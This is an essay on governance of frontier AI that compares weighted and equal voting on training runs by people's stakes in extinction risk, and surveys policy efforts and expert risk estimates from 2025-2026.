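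A few people hold the formal power in each company. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with a much smaller share of the stock, because his shares carry ten votes each. OpenAI's board answers to a nonprofit foundation, which held about 26 percent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose most of the directors. The OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements are meant to keep control away from the people who profit most, but investors still have influence because a company that needs billions of dollars for its next training run has to keep them willing to pay. Investors may have earned some of that influence by risking their own money, but the extinction risk they take also endangers other people's lives.

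### Washington

The US government could restrain the companies by law, but so far it has mostly asked them to restrain themselves. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord commits each company to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

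An outside auditor could tell the public things that OpenAI took months to tell Australia, but only if the auditor can publish. Auditors also cannot stop a training run. The accord gives people outside the United States no say. American voters at least have an indirect say, because they can replace the government that chose a voluntary accord over a law.

Washington uses its power more firmly against China. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get with an export license. In November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese organizations' access to the advanced processors they had been renting in data centers abroad. These rules do much more than the accord to limit who can train frontier models.

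### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that the talks took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

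During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI".

The channel would matter most if something like the Medicare breach happened between two governments that distrust each other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either side would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer the call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first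 need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise the US government might learn of a breach in China as late as the Australian government learned of the one in Australia.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check this. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a clear change from his position in September. KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would come.

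The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November 27. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had proposed an ambitious agenda in which the two sides would agree first on what counts as a major risk, then on which incidents a country must report, how fast, and what happens if it doesn't. The commentary also called for more countries to have a voice, arguing that the whole of society will bear the consequences. That is close to the all-affected principle, though it comes from one of the two governments in the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects much less, and told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

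### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has legal powers over frontier models that no American agency has under the accord. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the 2024 AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

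The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests of a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million.

These powers come from access to the European market, so they are strongest over models that companies sell there. A company could train a dangerous model elsewhere and not release it in Europe, and the Act largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, so a similar breach in Denmark might have fallen outside the Act. This is a serious gap for extinction risk, because a system that is never sold in Europe could still kill people there.

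### Stakes and influence compared

A rough calculation shows how far influence over frontier AI is from being proportional to stakes. Suppose a training run adds a 1 percent risk of extinction, and everyone has 40 good years left, so each person's expected loss is 0.4 years. The first column of the table counts only that loss. The second adds two years of other gains or losses for every American and none for anyone else, which greatly exaggerates the difference in stakes between Americans and other people. The third keeps the two years but lowers the risk to one in a million. All figures are gross stakes.

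| Share of the world's total stake | Danger only, 1% risk | Americans also have 2 years at stake, 1% risk | Americans also have 2 years at stake, one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 21% | almost 100% |
| European Union | 5% | 5% | almost 0 |
| China | 17% | 14% | almost 0 |
| Everyone else | 73% | 61% | almost 0 |

If the risk of human extinction from AI is 1 percent, most of the stake belongs to people outside the United States, China and the European Union, even on assumptions that favor Americans. Those people elect none of the governments in the dialogue, and few of them have a role in any frontier company. In its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, the United Nations trade and development body, UNCTAD, counted 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that took part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. If the risk is one in a million,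 excluding them is much easier to defend as far as extinction is concerned. This is one reason some proposals would set global limits on the risk separately from decisions about jobs and profits.

Some people within the three powers also have little influence. Chinese citizens have a government that takes part in decisions about frontier AI, but they can't vote it out. Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI can vote, but they are a small group, and the president and Congress they help elect have let the companies set the pace of training.

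People who control a frontier company are in the opposite position. Despite a founder's enormous fortune, her gross stake in years of good life may be only a few times the farmer's, and her net stake may be smaller than the farmer's. She still helps decide whether the run happens, while the farmer may not hear about it until it is over.

People who live near a planned data center also have more influence than their stake would suggest. Noise from a data center is a small harm compared to losing a career, but a town can often refuse a building permit, while AI companies don't need junior programmers' permission to train a model that does their work.

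## Deciding everything at once or dividing the decision into parts

Towns now decide on data centers and companies decide on training runs, but nobody planned that division. Two arrangements based on the proportionality principle could replace it. People could hold a single vote on each training run, with each person's vote weighted by their stake in all its effects. Or they could vote on the danger of extinction separately from jobs, profits and building sites.

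### One vote on everything

Suppose the investor, the worker and the farmer each have 40 good years to lose. Leaving extinction aside, a training run would make the investor 5 years better off and the worker 1 year worse off, and would not affect the farmer. Each person's net stake is that change minus the years she can expect to lose to the added risk of extinction.

| | Added risk 1% | Added risk 5% | Added risk 20% |
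|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the risk, per person | 0.4 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| Investor's net stake | 4.6, for | 3, for | 3, against |
| Worker's net stake | 1.4, against | 3, against | 9, against |
| Farmer's net stake | 0.4, against | 2, against | 8, against |
| Votes weighted by net stake | passes 4.6–1.8 | fails 3–5 | fails 0–20 |
| Votes weighted by gross stake | passes 5.4–1.8 | passes 7–5 | fails 0–30 |
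| One vote each | fails 1–2 | fails 1–2 | fails 0–3 |

At a 1 percent risk, the investor outvotes the other two, who would win 2–1 with equal votes. At 20 percent, all three oppose the run, so the voting rule makes no difference.

With net weights, the run passes as long as the added risk is below 3.3 percent, the level at which the three people's combined expected loss equals their combined gain of 4 years. With gross weights, it passes up to 10 percent. At 5 percent, the run passes with gross weights even though it leaves the three of them 2 years worse off in total.

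Anyone who accepts the welfare argument for proportional votes should be content with the result at 1 percent, because the total rises by 2.8 years. But the farmer gets none of that increase, and she takes a 1 percent chance of dying so that somebody else can be better off.

The example exaggerates the investor's power, because the world has far more farmers than investors. With 10 million investors, 10 million displaced workers and 8 billion people in the farmer's position, the run would pass only if the added risk were below about one in 8,000. At that risk, an investor's vote would count about 1,000 times as much as a farmer's, though farmers would greatly outnumber investors. So a single weighted vote protects the farmers fairly well when few people gain. But if a billion of the world's eight billion people gained 5 years each and the rest gained nothing, the vote would approve risks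 of up to 1.6 percent for everybody.

### When a shared danger gives people equal votes

The farmer's stake comes entirely from the danger, so comparing other people's stakes with hers tells us how far a shared danger makes votes equal. For someone with another gain or loss of g, the comparison is

her net stake ÷ the farmer's net stake = |g ÷ (Δp·L) − 1|

This is close to 1 if Δp·L, the expected loss from the added risk, is much larger than g. It also equals 1 if g is exactly twice Δp·L. At a risk of 6.25 percent, the investor and the farmer each have a net stake of 2.5 years but vote on opposite sides, and any other risk makes their votes unequal. It generally isn't enough for L to be larger than g, so the argument that death matters more than a dividend fails. At a risk of 1 percent, the 40 years that the farmer could lose count as 0.4, while the investor's 5 years count in full.

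Among people who, like the farmer, oppose the run, a person's voting weight is within 10 percent of the farmer's only if her expected loss from the risk is at least ten times her other gain or loss. The worker loses 1 year, so the added risk must be at least 25 percent. If L is 40, the investor's weight is never that close while she opposes the run. Even when extinction is certain, the formula gives her 35 votes and the farmer 40. L could be 400 if people would lose much more than their own remaining years, because they care about their children or about humanity's future. The investor would then oppose the run with a weight within 10 percent of the farmer's once the risk reached 12.5 percent.

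An equal danger therefore reliably gives people nearly equal influence only if the danger is great, or if extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs everything else in their lives.

Using gross stakes does not equalize votes any better. The investor's gross stake remains more than twice the farmer's until the added risk reaches 12.5 percent, where her net stake is zero.

### Voting on the danger separately

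The alternative is to decide the extinction risk separately from the weighted vote. Everyone in the world would get one vote on a ceiling for the added risk of extinction that any company or government may impose. Smaller groups would decide the rest within that ceiling.

| Question | Who votes | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| How much extinction risk to allow | Everyone in the world | One each |
| Whether a model may go on sale in a country | People in that country | One each, or by stake |
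| Rules on layoffs and retraining | Workers, employers and customers | By stake |
| Where to put a data center | People nearby | One each |
| How to spend taxes on AI profits | Taxpayers and people who lost income | By stake |

The lower rows follow subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest unit able to handle a decision should make it, which the European Union has adopted. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive part of this principle from proportionality, and note that the usual version also depends on which body is most able to deal with the problem. For extinction risk, stakes and ability both favor a worldwide body, because everyone has a stake and no town could contain a dangerous system by itself.

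In the 1990s the economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger went further and proposed a separate government for each task, with its own elections and taxes. Each would cover the area its task affects, so a person might belong to a water district that follows a river and a school district that follows a town. American school districts already work roughly like this. For AI, this would mean one worldwide body for extinction risk and much smaller ones for noise or retraining.

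Frey and Eichenberger also wanted these governments to compete, with members free to leave one that served them badly. Nobody could leave the area affected by human extinction, so members of the worldwide body would need strong voting rights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly think that in companies and families, the option of leaving rarely makes up for having no say.

Some of the smaller votes already happen, though nobody has ever held the worldwide one. In the US elections of November 2026, communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centers and passed about 33 restrictive ones, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, using tracking that Tom's Hardware cited. Voters mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Landes warns against treating these results as support for a ban on superintelligence, which seems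 right, since people were deciding what to allow in their own communities.

A practical advantage of dividing the decision is that officials don't have to estimate the chance of extinction before handing out ballots, although somebody still has to judge afterwards whether a particular training run stays under the permitted level of risk.

### How people would vote on a ceiling

The investor would want the run at any risk up to 12.5 percent, which is her gain divided by the years she could lose (5 ÷ 40). The worker and the farmer gain nothing from the run, so they would accept no risk, and any ceiling above zero loses 2–1. If most people in the world expect to gain nothing from frontier AI, a worldwide vote would probably ban it, including runs that would do more good than harm in total.

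If the three people split their combined gain of 4 years equally, however, each would be 1.33 years better off and would accept a risk of up to 3.3 percent. This is the same level at which the single vote with net weights went against the run. An equal vote on the danger can therefore give the same answer as a weighted vote on everything, provided those who impose the risk share the gains. Companies that wanted a risk ceiling above zero would have a reason to offer the farmer something.

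The offer would have to be binding, though. Suppose the world approved a ceiling of 2 percent because everyone expected a share, and the investor's country then voted to keep the money. The farmer would have taken the risk for nothing. The same training run creates both the danger and the gains, so any agreement on sharing would have to come before the vote on the ceiling or be part of it. That would rejoin two questions the division was supposed to separate.

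The case for dividing also looks weaker if the person with the most to gain is a cancer patient rather than an investor. Suppose a drug designed by the new system would give her 5 more years. At a risk of 1 percent, the weighted vote would let her outvote the worker and the farmer, while an equal vote on the ceiling would let them refuse. Refusing her seems much harsher than refusing an investor her profits, although the numbers are the same. So part of the equal vote's appeal seems to come from thinking that profit is a bad reason to endanger people.

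A defender could answer that even a dying patient may not force strangers into a risky drug trial that might save her. This is a good answer, but it relies on a right not to be endangered without consent, which the proportionality principle doesn't imply. Someone who thinks only total welfare matters will see no reason to divide the decision unless officials are likely to get the weights wrong.

### A ceiling for many training runs

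A ceiling on the risk from each run would not limit the total risk. If every run could add a 1 percent chance of extinction, 20 runs would together carry about an 18 percent chance. To limit the total, all the runs over some period would have to share one ceiling.

Somebody would then have to decide who gets to use the budget. A 1 percent budget might allow one company to take a risk of 1 percent, or ten companies to take about 0.1 percent each. This decision is about gains, in which people's stakes are very unequal, so the fact that everyone faces the same danger doesn't justify leaving it to the worldwide vote. One solution would be to sell shares of the budget and divide the money among everyone in the world, which would also give the farmer a reason to accept a ceiling above zero.

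### Small harms that add up

Some decisions that look local could contribute to a worldwide catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system would suddenly cause a disaster, from "accumulative" risks, in which smaller harms would weaken society until some shock caused an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the accumulative kind with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which no single AI system is a threat to humanity. Fake media have destroyed people's trust in what they see, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack carried out with AI cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into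 larger wars.

If she is right, a vote on job losses or surveillance is partly a vote on catastrophe, and outsiders have a stake in it. Suppose a project would give each of a town's 10,000 residents a benefit worth a year of life but add a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Each person in the world would lose about 21 minutes of expected life, for a total of 320,000 years, which is 32 times what the town would gain. The town would have the larger stake only if the risk were below about one in 32 million.

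Nobody can estimate risks that small, so applying this strictly would give everyone a say in every decision, as Goodin's version of the all-affected principle did. A workable rule would leave a decision to the town unless someone could describe a plausible way for it to contribute to a catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh's story is a thought experiment, and she doesn't estimate how likely it is. She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That connection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread widely, but a weaker reason to expect it to kill everyone. Her definition of an existential catastrophe also includes a permanent decline that people survive. The case for giving everyone an equal vote is weaker for such a decline, because survivors would fare very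 differently depending on where they lived and what they owned.

She recommends central control for decisive risks, similar to the international system that limits nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. She would combine the two in tiers. In a divided decision, that could mean local bodies keep their votes but report harms to the worldwide body, which could step in when the total became dangerous. She leaves open how much harm would be too much.

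### Packages that everyone rejects

Even without a catastrophe, separate votes can produce a set of decisions that nobody wants. The table shows three proposals and their effects in years of good life.

| | Investor | Worker | Farmer | One vote each | Weighted by stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make layoffs easier | +1 | −3 | +1 | passes 2–1 | fails 2–3 |
| Build a data center on farmland | +1 | +1 | −3 | passes 2–1 | fails 2–3 |
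| Tax AI profits heavily | −3 | +1 | +1 | passes 2–1 | fails 2–3 |
| All three together | −1 | −1 | −1 | fails 0–3 | fails 0–3 |

If each person has one vote, all three proposals pass, and everyone ends up a year worse off than if all three had failed. This is the paradox of the referenda again, which in Angell and Huseby's example blocked three proposals that all the voters would have been glad to pass together. Weighting votes by stakes solves the problem here too.

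Weighting votes by stakes doesn't solve the problem when the people who would object belong to a different electorate. Suppose two countries each consider letting their companies train models with fewer safety tests. Dropping the tests would leave a country's own residents 2 years better off, after allowing for the danger to themselves, but would cost each resident of the other country 3 years. Both countries vote to drop the tests, and everyone ends up a year worse off. Weighting the votes within each country would change nothing. A ceiling on extinction risk that both populations voted on together would prevent this, which is a strong argument for deciding extinction risk globally even if everything else stays local.

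### Who draws the lines

Whoever sorts decisions into global and local ones has a great deal of power. A data center makes noise, which affects the neighbors, and it may also provide the computing power for a dangerous training run, which affects everyone. A town that wants the jobs can approve the data center if it counts as a local matter, but people on other continents can block it if it counts as a global one.

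Governments would probably disagree about where the lines belong. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses why countries in the Global South see AI's risks differently from the few countries that lead its development. If the leading countries wrote the list of global dangers, they might omit harms that worry other countries, leaving those harms to governments that have little reason to act on them.

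The order of the votes matters too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention a result from voting theory that, on questions with several dimensions, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any decision to almost any other. Suppose the investor, the worker and the farmer vote on how to share revenue worth 6 years, starting from 2 each. The investor and the worker vote to take 3 each and leave the farmer nothing. The investor and the farmer then vote for a split of 4 and 2, leaving the worker nothing. Finally, the worker and the farmer vote to give the worker 1 and the farmer 5. Each change won 2–1, so whoever chose when to stop voting controlled how the money was shared. Weights that give priority to the worse off would avoid this, since the equal split would beat all the others.

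People could vote on how to divide the decision, but somebody would first have to decide who gets to vote. An equal worldwide vote is a reasonable way to end this regress, because everyone has a stake in which dangers count as shared.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

In 2025, two campaigns tried to get governments to agree on a worldwide limit before anything else. One of them, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, was launched in September by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French center, said that if countries can't agree on what they want from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do" (quoted in HOLO, *Global Call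 for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). The organizers call red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which rival governments can agree.

The equal stake in extinction is a good argument for dividing the decision. The United States and China can't both win a race for profits and power, but each would lose everything if humanity went extinct, so it should be easier for them to agree on a limit to prevent extinction than on how to divide the gains.

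The organizers don't endorse any particular red lines, but they give examples. Several concern extinction fairly directly, such as bans on giving AI control over nuclear launches and on building systems that can copy or improve themselves without permission. Others would ban AI systems for social scoring or for generating images of child abuse. These other bans may well be good laws, but they address harms that affect some people much more than others, so the argument for an equal worldwide vote doesn't cover them. A red line also differs from a ceiling on risk. Inspectors can check whether a company has crossed a red line without estimating the probability of extinction, but a company could cross none of them and still run a large risk.

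The organizers propose a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body to check compliance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments would negotiate the limits, and ordinary people would have a say only through their governments. If each country had one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, a person in Barbados would have about 5,000 times the voting weight of a person in India.

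The second campaign was the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), it came out on October 22 with supporters as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. More than 71,000 people have signed it. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably.

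The two conditions sensibly divide the decision, with scientists judging how dangerous superintelligence is and the public judging whether to accept the danger. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree or how strongly. If a majority of Americans were enough, most of the people exposed to the risk would have no say. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 percent of people in the organizers' own polling agreed with the statement and 5 percent preferred the status quo. A gap that wide probably reflects real unease, but a poll by campaigners is a poor substitute for a vote held after both sides have made their case.

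### What came of the two campaigns

The organizers of the red lines campaign hoped that governments would endorse some initial limits at a summit in India in February 2026, define them further at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and start work on a treaty by the end of the year. They report that they held six workshops in five countries and that the same six areas of risk came up every time, including loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

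Governments are still far from an agreement. On November 23, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods of checking risks and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Even if governments develop the framework within a year, the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

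More countries are at least taking part. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* reports his remark that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never joined such discussions. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often can't influence rules that concern them. She also wanted every country to be free to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. Together, these two positions roughly divide the decision into a worldwide limit and local choices.

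OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, look at AI from commercial, national and human points of view. They want companies to keep competing but to accept common limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor what a model does, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

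OpenAI says that society should decide how far AI may go, but according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and a company that measures its own distance from the limit has much of the power to decide where the limit is.

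In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, whatever scientists or the public later thought. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version defines the banned systems partly by whether they could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the training of any model that uses at least 10²⁵ calculations until a new federal department had written safety rules. American lawmakers would therefore vote on the shared danger and the domestic rules in one law. People in other countries would have a say only through the international agreements the bill calls for, which Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes as possibly one of the bill's biggest challenges.

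Both versions of the bill were still in committee when Democrats won control of Congress in November. Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Trump could veto it, and his administration has ruled out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models.

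## When people disagree about the probability of catastrophe

If a person has 40 good years left and nothing else at stake in a training run, her stake is Δp × 40, where Δp is the added risk of extinction. Officials can estimate her remaining years from ordinary statistics, but no statistics exist for Δp, because humanity has never died out, so they have to rely on someone's judgment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists judgments of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from under 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists.

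### Published estimates

In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading venues, and asked 1,321 of them how probable it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15 percent of the researchers she contacted had responded, and that unworried researchers may have ignored the survey. Grace defends her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and says that people underrate it because of misunderstandings.

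Newer surveys of researchers are much smaller. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI, and more than four in ten saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction before 2050, or of a comparable permanent loss of human control. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others called it low, and still others thought too little was known to give a figure.

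These surveys measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, but a stake depends on how much more likely one option makes it than another. The Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to measuring this. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records of prediction) about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

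| Chance of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 0.92 | 4 | 8 |

A farmer with 40 years left should look mainly at the risk by 2050, since a catastrophe in 2095 would come after her death. An added risk of 4 percentage points of a catastrophe soon would shorten her life expectancy by 0.16 years if the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity and by 1.6 years if it killed everyone. These figures are a rough guide to her stake in one training run, because no single run determines whether the whole world gets slow or rapid progress.

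*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses far more pessimistic figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if companies develop AI at full speed and 40 percent if developers have to make a documented case for safety. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the 35-point difference would shorten the farmer's life expectancy by 14 years, almost nine times as much.

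Researchers give their estimates with different time frames and conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI.

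Some well-known estimates of AI risk aren't about extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, where "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths are about one in 8,000 people, so an official who mistook that 10 percent for a chance of extinction would overestimate everyone's stake by a factor of thousands.

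The public's answers are harder to interpret. In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Yet members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 35 percent chance to a far smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it 62 percent. The two samples differ, and many people probably take "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "it could happen".

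More discussion might not produce agreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, specialists and superforecasters debated existential risks for months and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. The median AI specialist still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Those estimates are too old to use now, but the groups' continued disagreement is still informative.

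### Four rules for a divided group

Suppose ten people vote on a training run that would make each of them a year better off, leaving extinction aside. Each has 40 years to lose, so the run is worth the danger if the added risk is below 2.5 percent (1 ÷ 40). Six people think the risk is 0.1 percent and vote for the run. The other four think it is 20 percent and vote against it. Officials could weight their votes by one of four rules:

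- The own-estimate rule calculates each person's net stake from her own estimate of the risk.
- The common-estimate rule calculates everyone's net stake from one official figure, such as 5 percent.
- The possible-loss rule ignores probability and counts the full 40 years a person could lose, plus her other gain or loss.
- The range rule calculates the weights at both the lowest and the highest credible estimate, and requires a two-thirds majority for the riskier option each time.

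| Rule | Weight of a person who believes 0.1% | Weight of a person who believes 20% | Votes for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate | 0.96 | 7 | 5.8–28 | fails |
| Common estimate of 5% | 1 | 1 | 6–4 | passes |
| Possible loss | 41 | 41 | 246–164 | passes |
| Range from 0.1% to 20% | 0.96, then 7 | 0.96, then 7 | 60% for, both times | fails |

### Weighting votes by each person's own estimate

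If the ten people had nothing to gain from the run, someone who put the risk at 20 percent would have a stake of 8 years, and someone who put it at 0.1 percent would have a stake of 0.04 years. The own-estimate rule would give the first person 200 times the second person's vote. With Yampolskiy's and LeCun's figures, the ratio would be about 10,000.

The rule is less arbitrary than it looks, because the result depends on the average estimate when everyone has the same other gain g and the same loss L. Person i then adds g − pᵢL to the balance in favor of the run, where pᵢ is her estimate. The total for n people is n(g − p̄L), where p̄ is their average estimate, so the run passes exactly when p̄ is below g/L. With equal weights, it passes when more than half of the estimates are below g/L, so the median decides.

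An equal vote and the own-estimate rule can easily disagree. Imagine that the 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey voted on a run that offered each of them benefits worth 4 good years, and that each treated their own survey answer as the added risk. The break-even risk would be 10 percent. An equal vote would approve the run because the median answer was 5 percent, but the own-estimate rule would reject it because the mean was 16.2 percent. A group could reasonably want the mean to decide, since the median doesn't reflect how worried the worried people are.

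But the rule counts a belief twice, once when a person decides how to vote and again when officials decide how much her vote counts. The river household's ten hours of walking also determined both its vote on the village road and the weight of that vote, but those hours were a fact about that household, and other households could have different hours without anyone being mistaken. The risk from a particular training run is the same for the whole village, so the person with 200 times the votes has no more to lose than anyone else. She has a different opinion about the danger, and people who disagree about it can't all be right.

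The rule also takes votes away from people who haven't heard of the danger. A farmer who has never read about AI might put the risk at zero. If the run affected her in no other way, she would have no vote on it, even though it could kill her as easily as it could kill Yampolskiy.

Under this rule, opponents of the run can gain far more influence by exaggerating than supporters can. An opponent who claims to be certain of extinction has a weight of 39 (a loss of 40 years minus a gain of 1), while a supporter's weight is at most 1, which she gets by claiming that the risk is zero. One person who is certain, or pretends to be, can therefore outvote 38 people who see no danger. Forecasting contests discourage false claims by rewarding accuracy, but no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. One advantage of the rule is that no official chooses a probability for anyone else.

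### One official estimate

When a vote concerns only the danger, the common-estimate rule gives people with the same L the same weight, whatever the official estimate is. Two people with 40 years to lose each have a weight of 2 at an estimate of 5 percent and a weight of 8 at 20 percent. Officials don't have to announce an estimate, because it changes everyone's weight by the same factor. People's beliefs about the probability affect how they vote but not how much their votes count, so nobody gains weight by exaggerating it.

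This fits Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view that reasonably informed people may vote according to conflicting beliefs. Their weights measure the strength of a person's interests, and a belief about AI isn't an interest. Someone still has to decide which beliefs are reasonably informed, but because specialists disagree so widely, it would be safer not to disqualify anyone's vote for being poorly informed.

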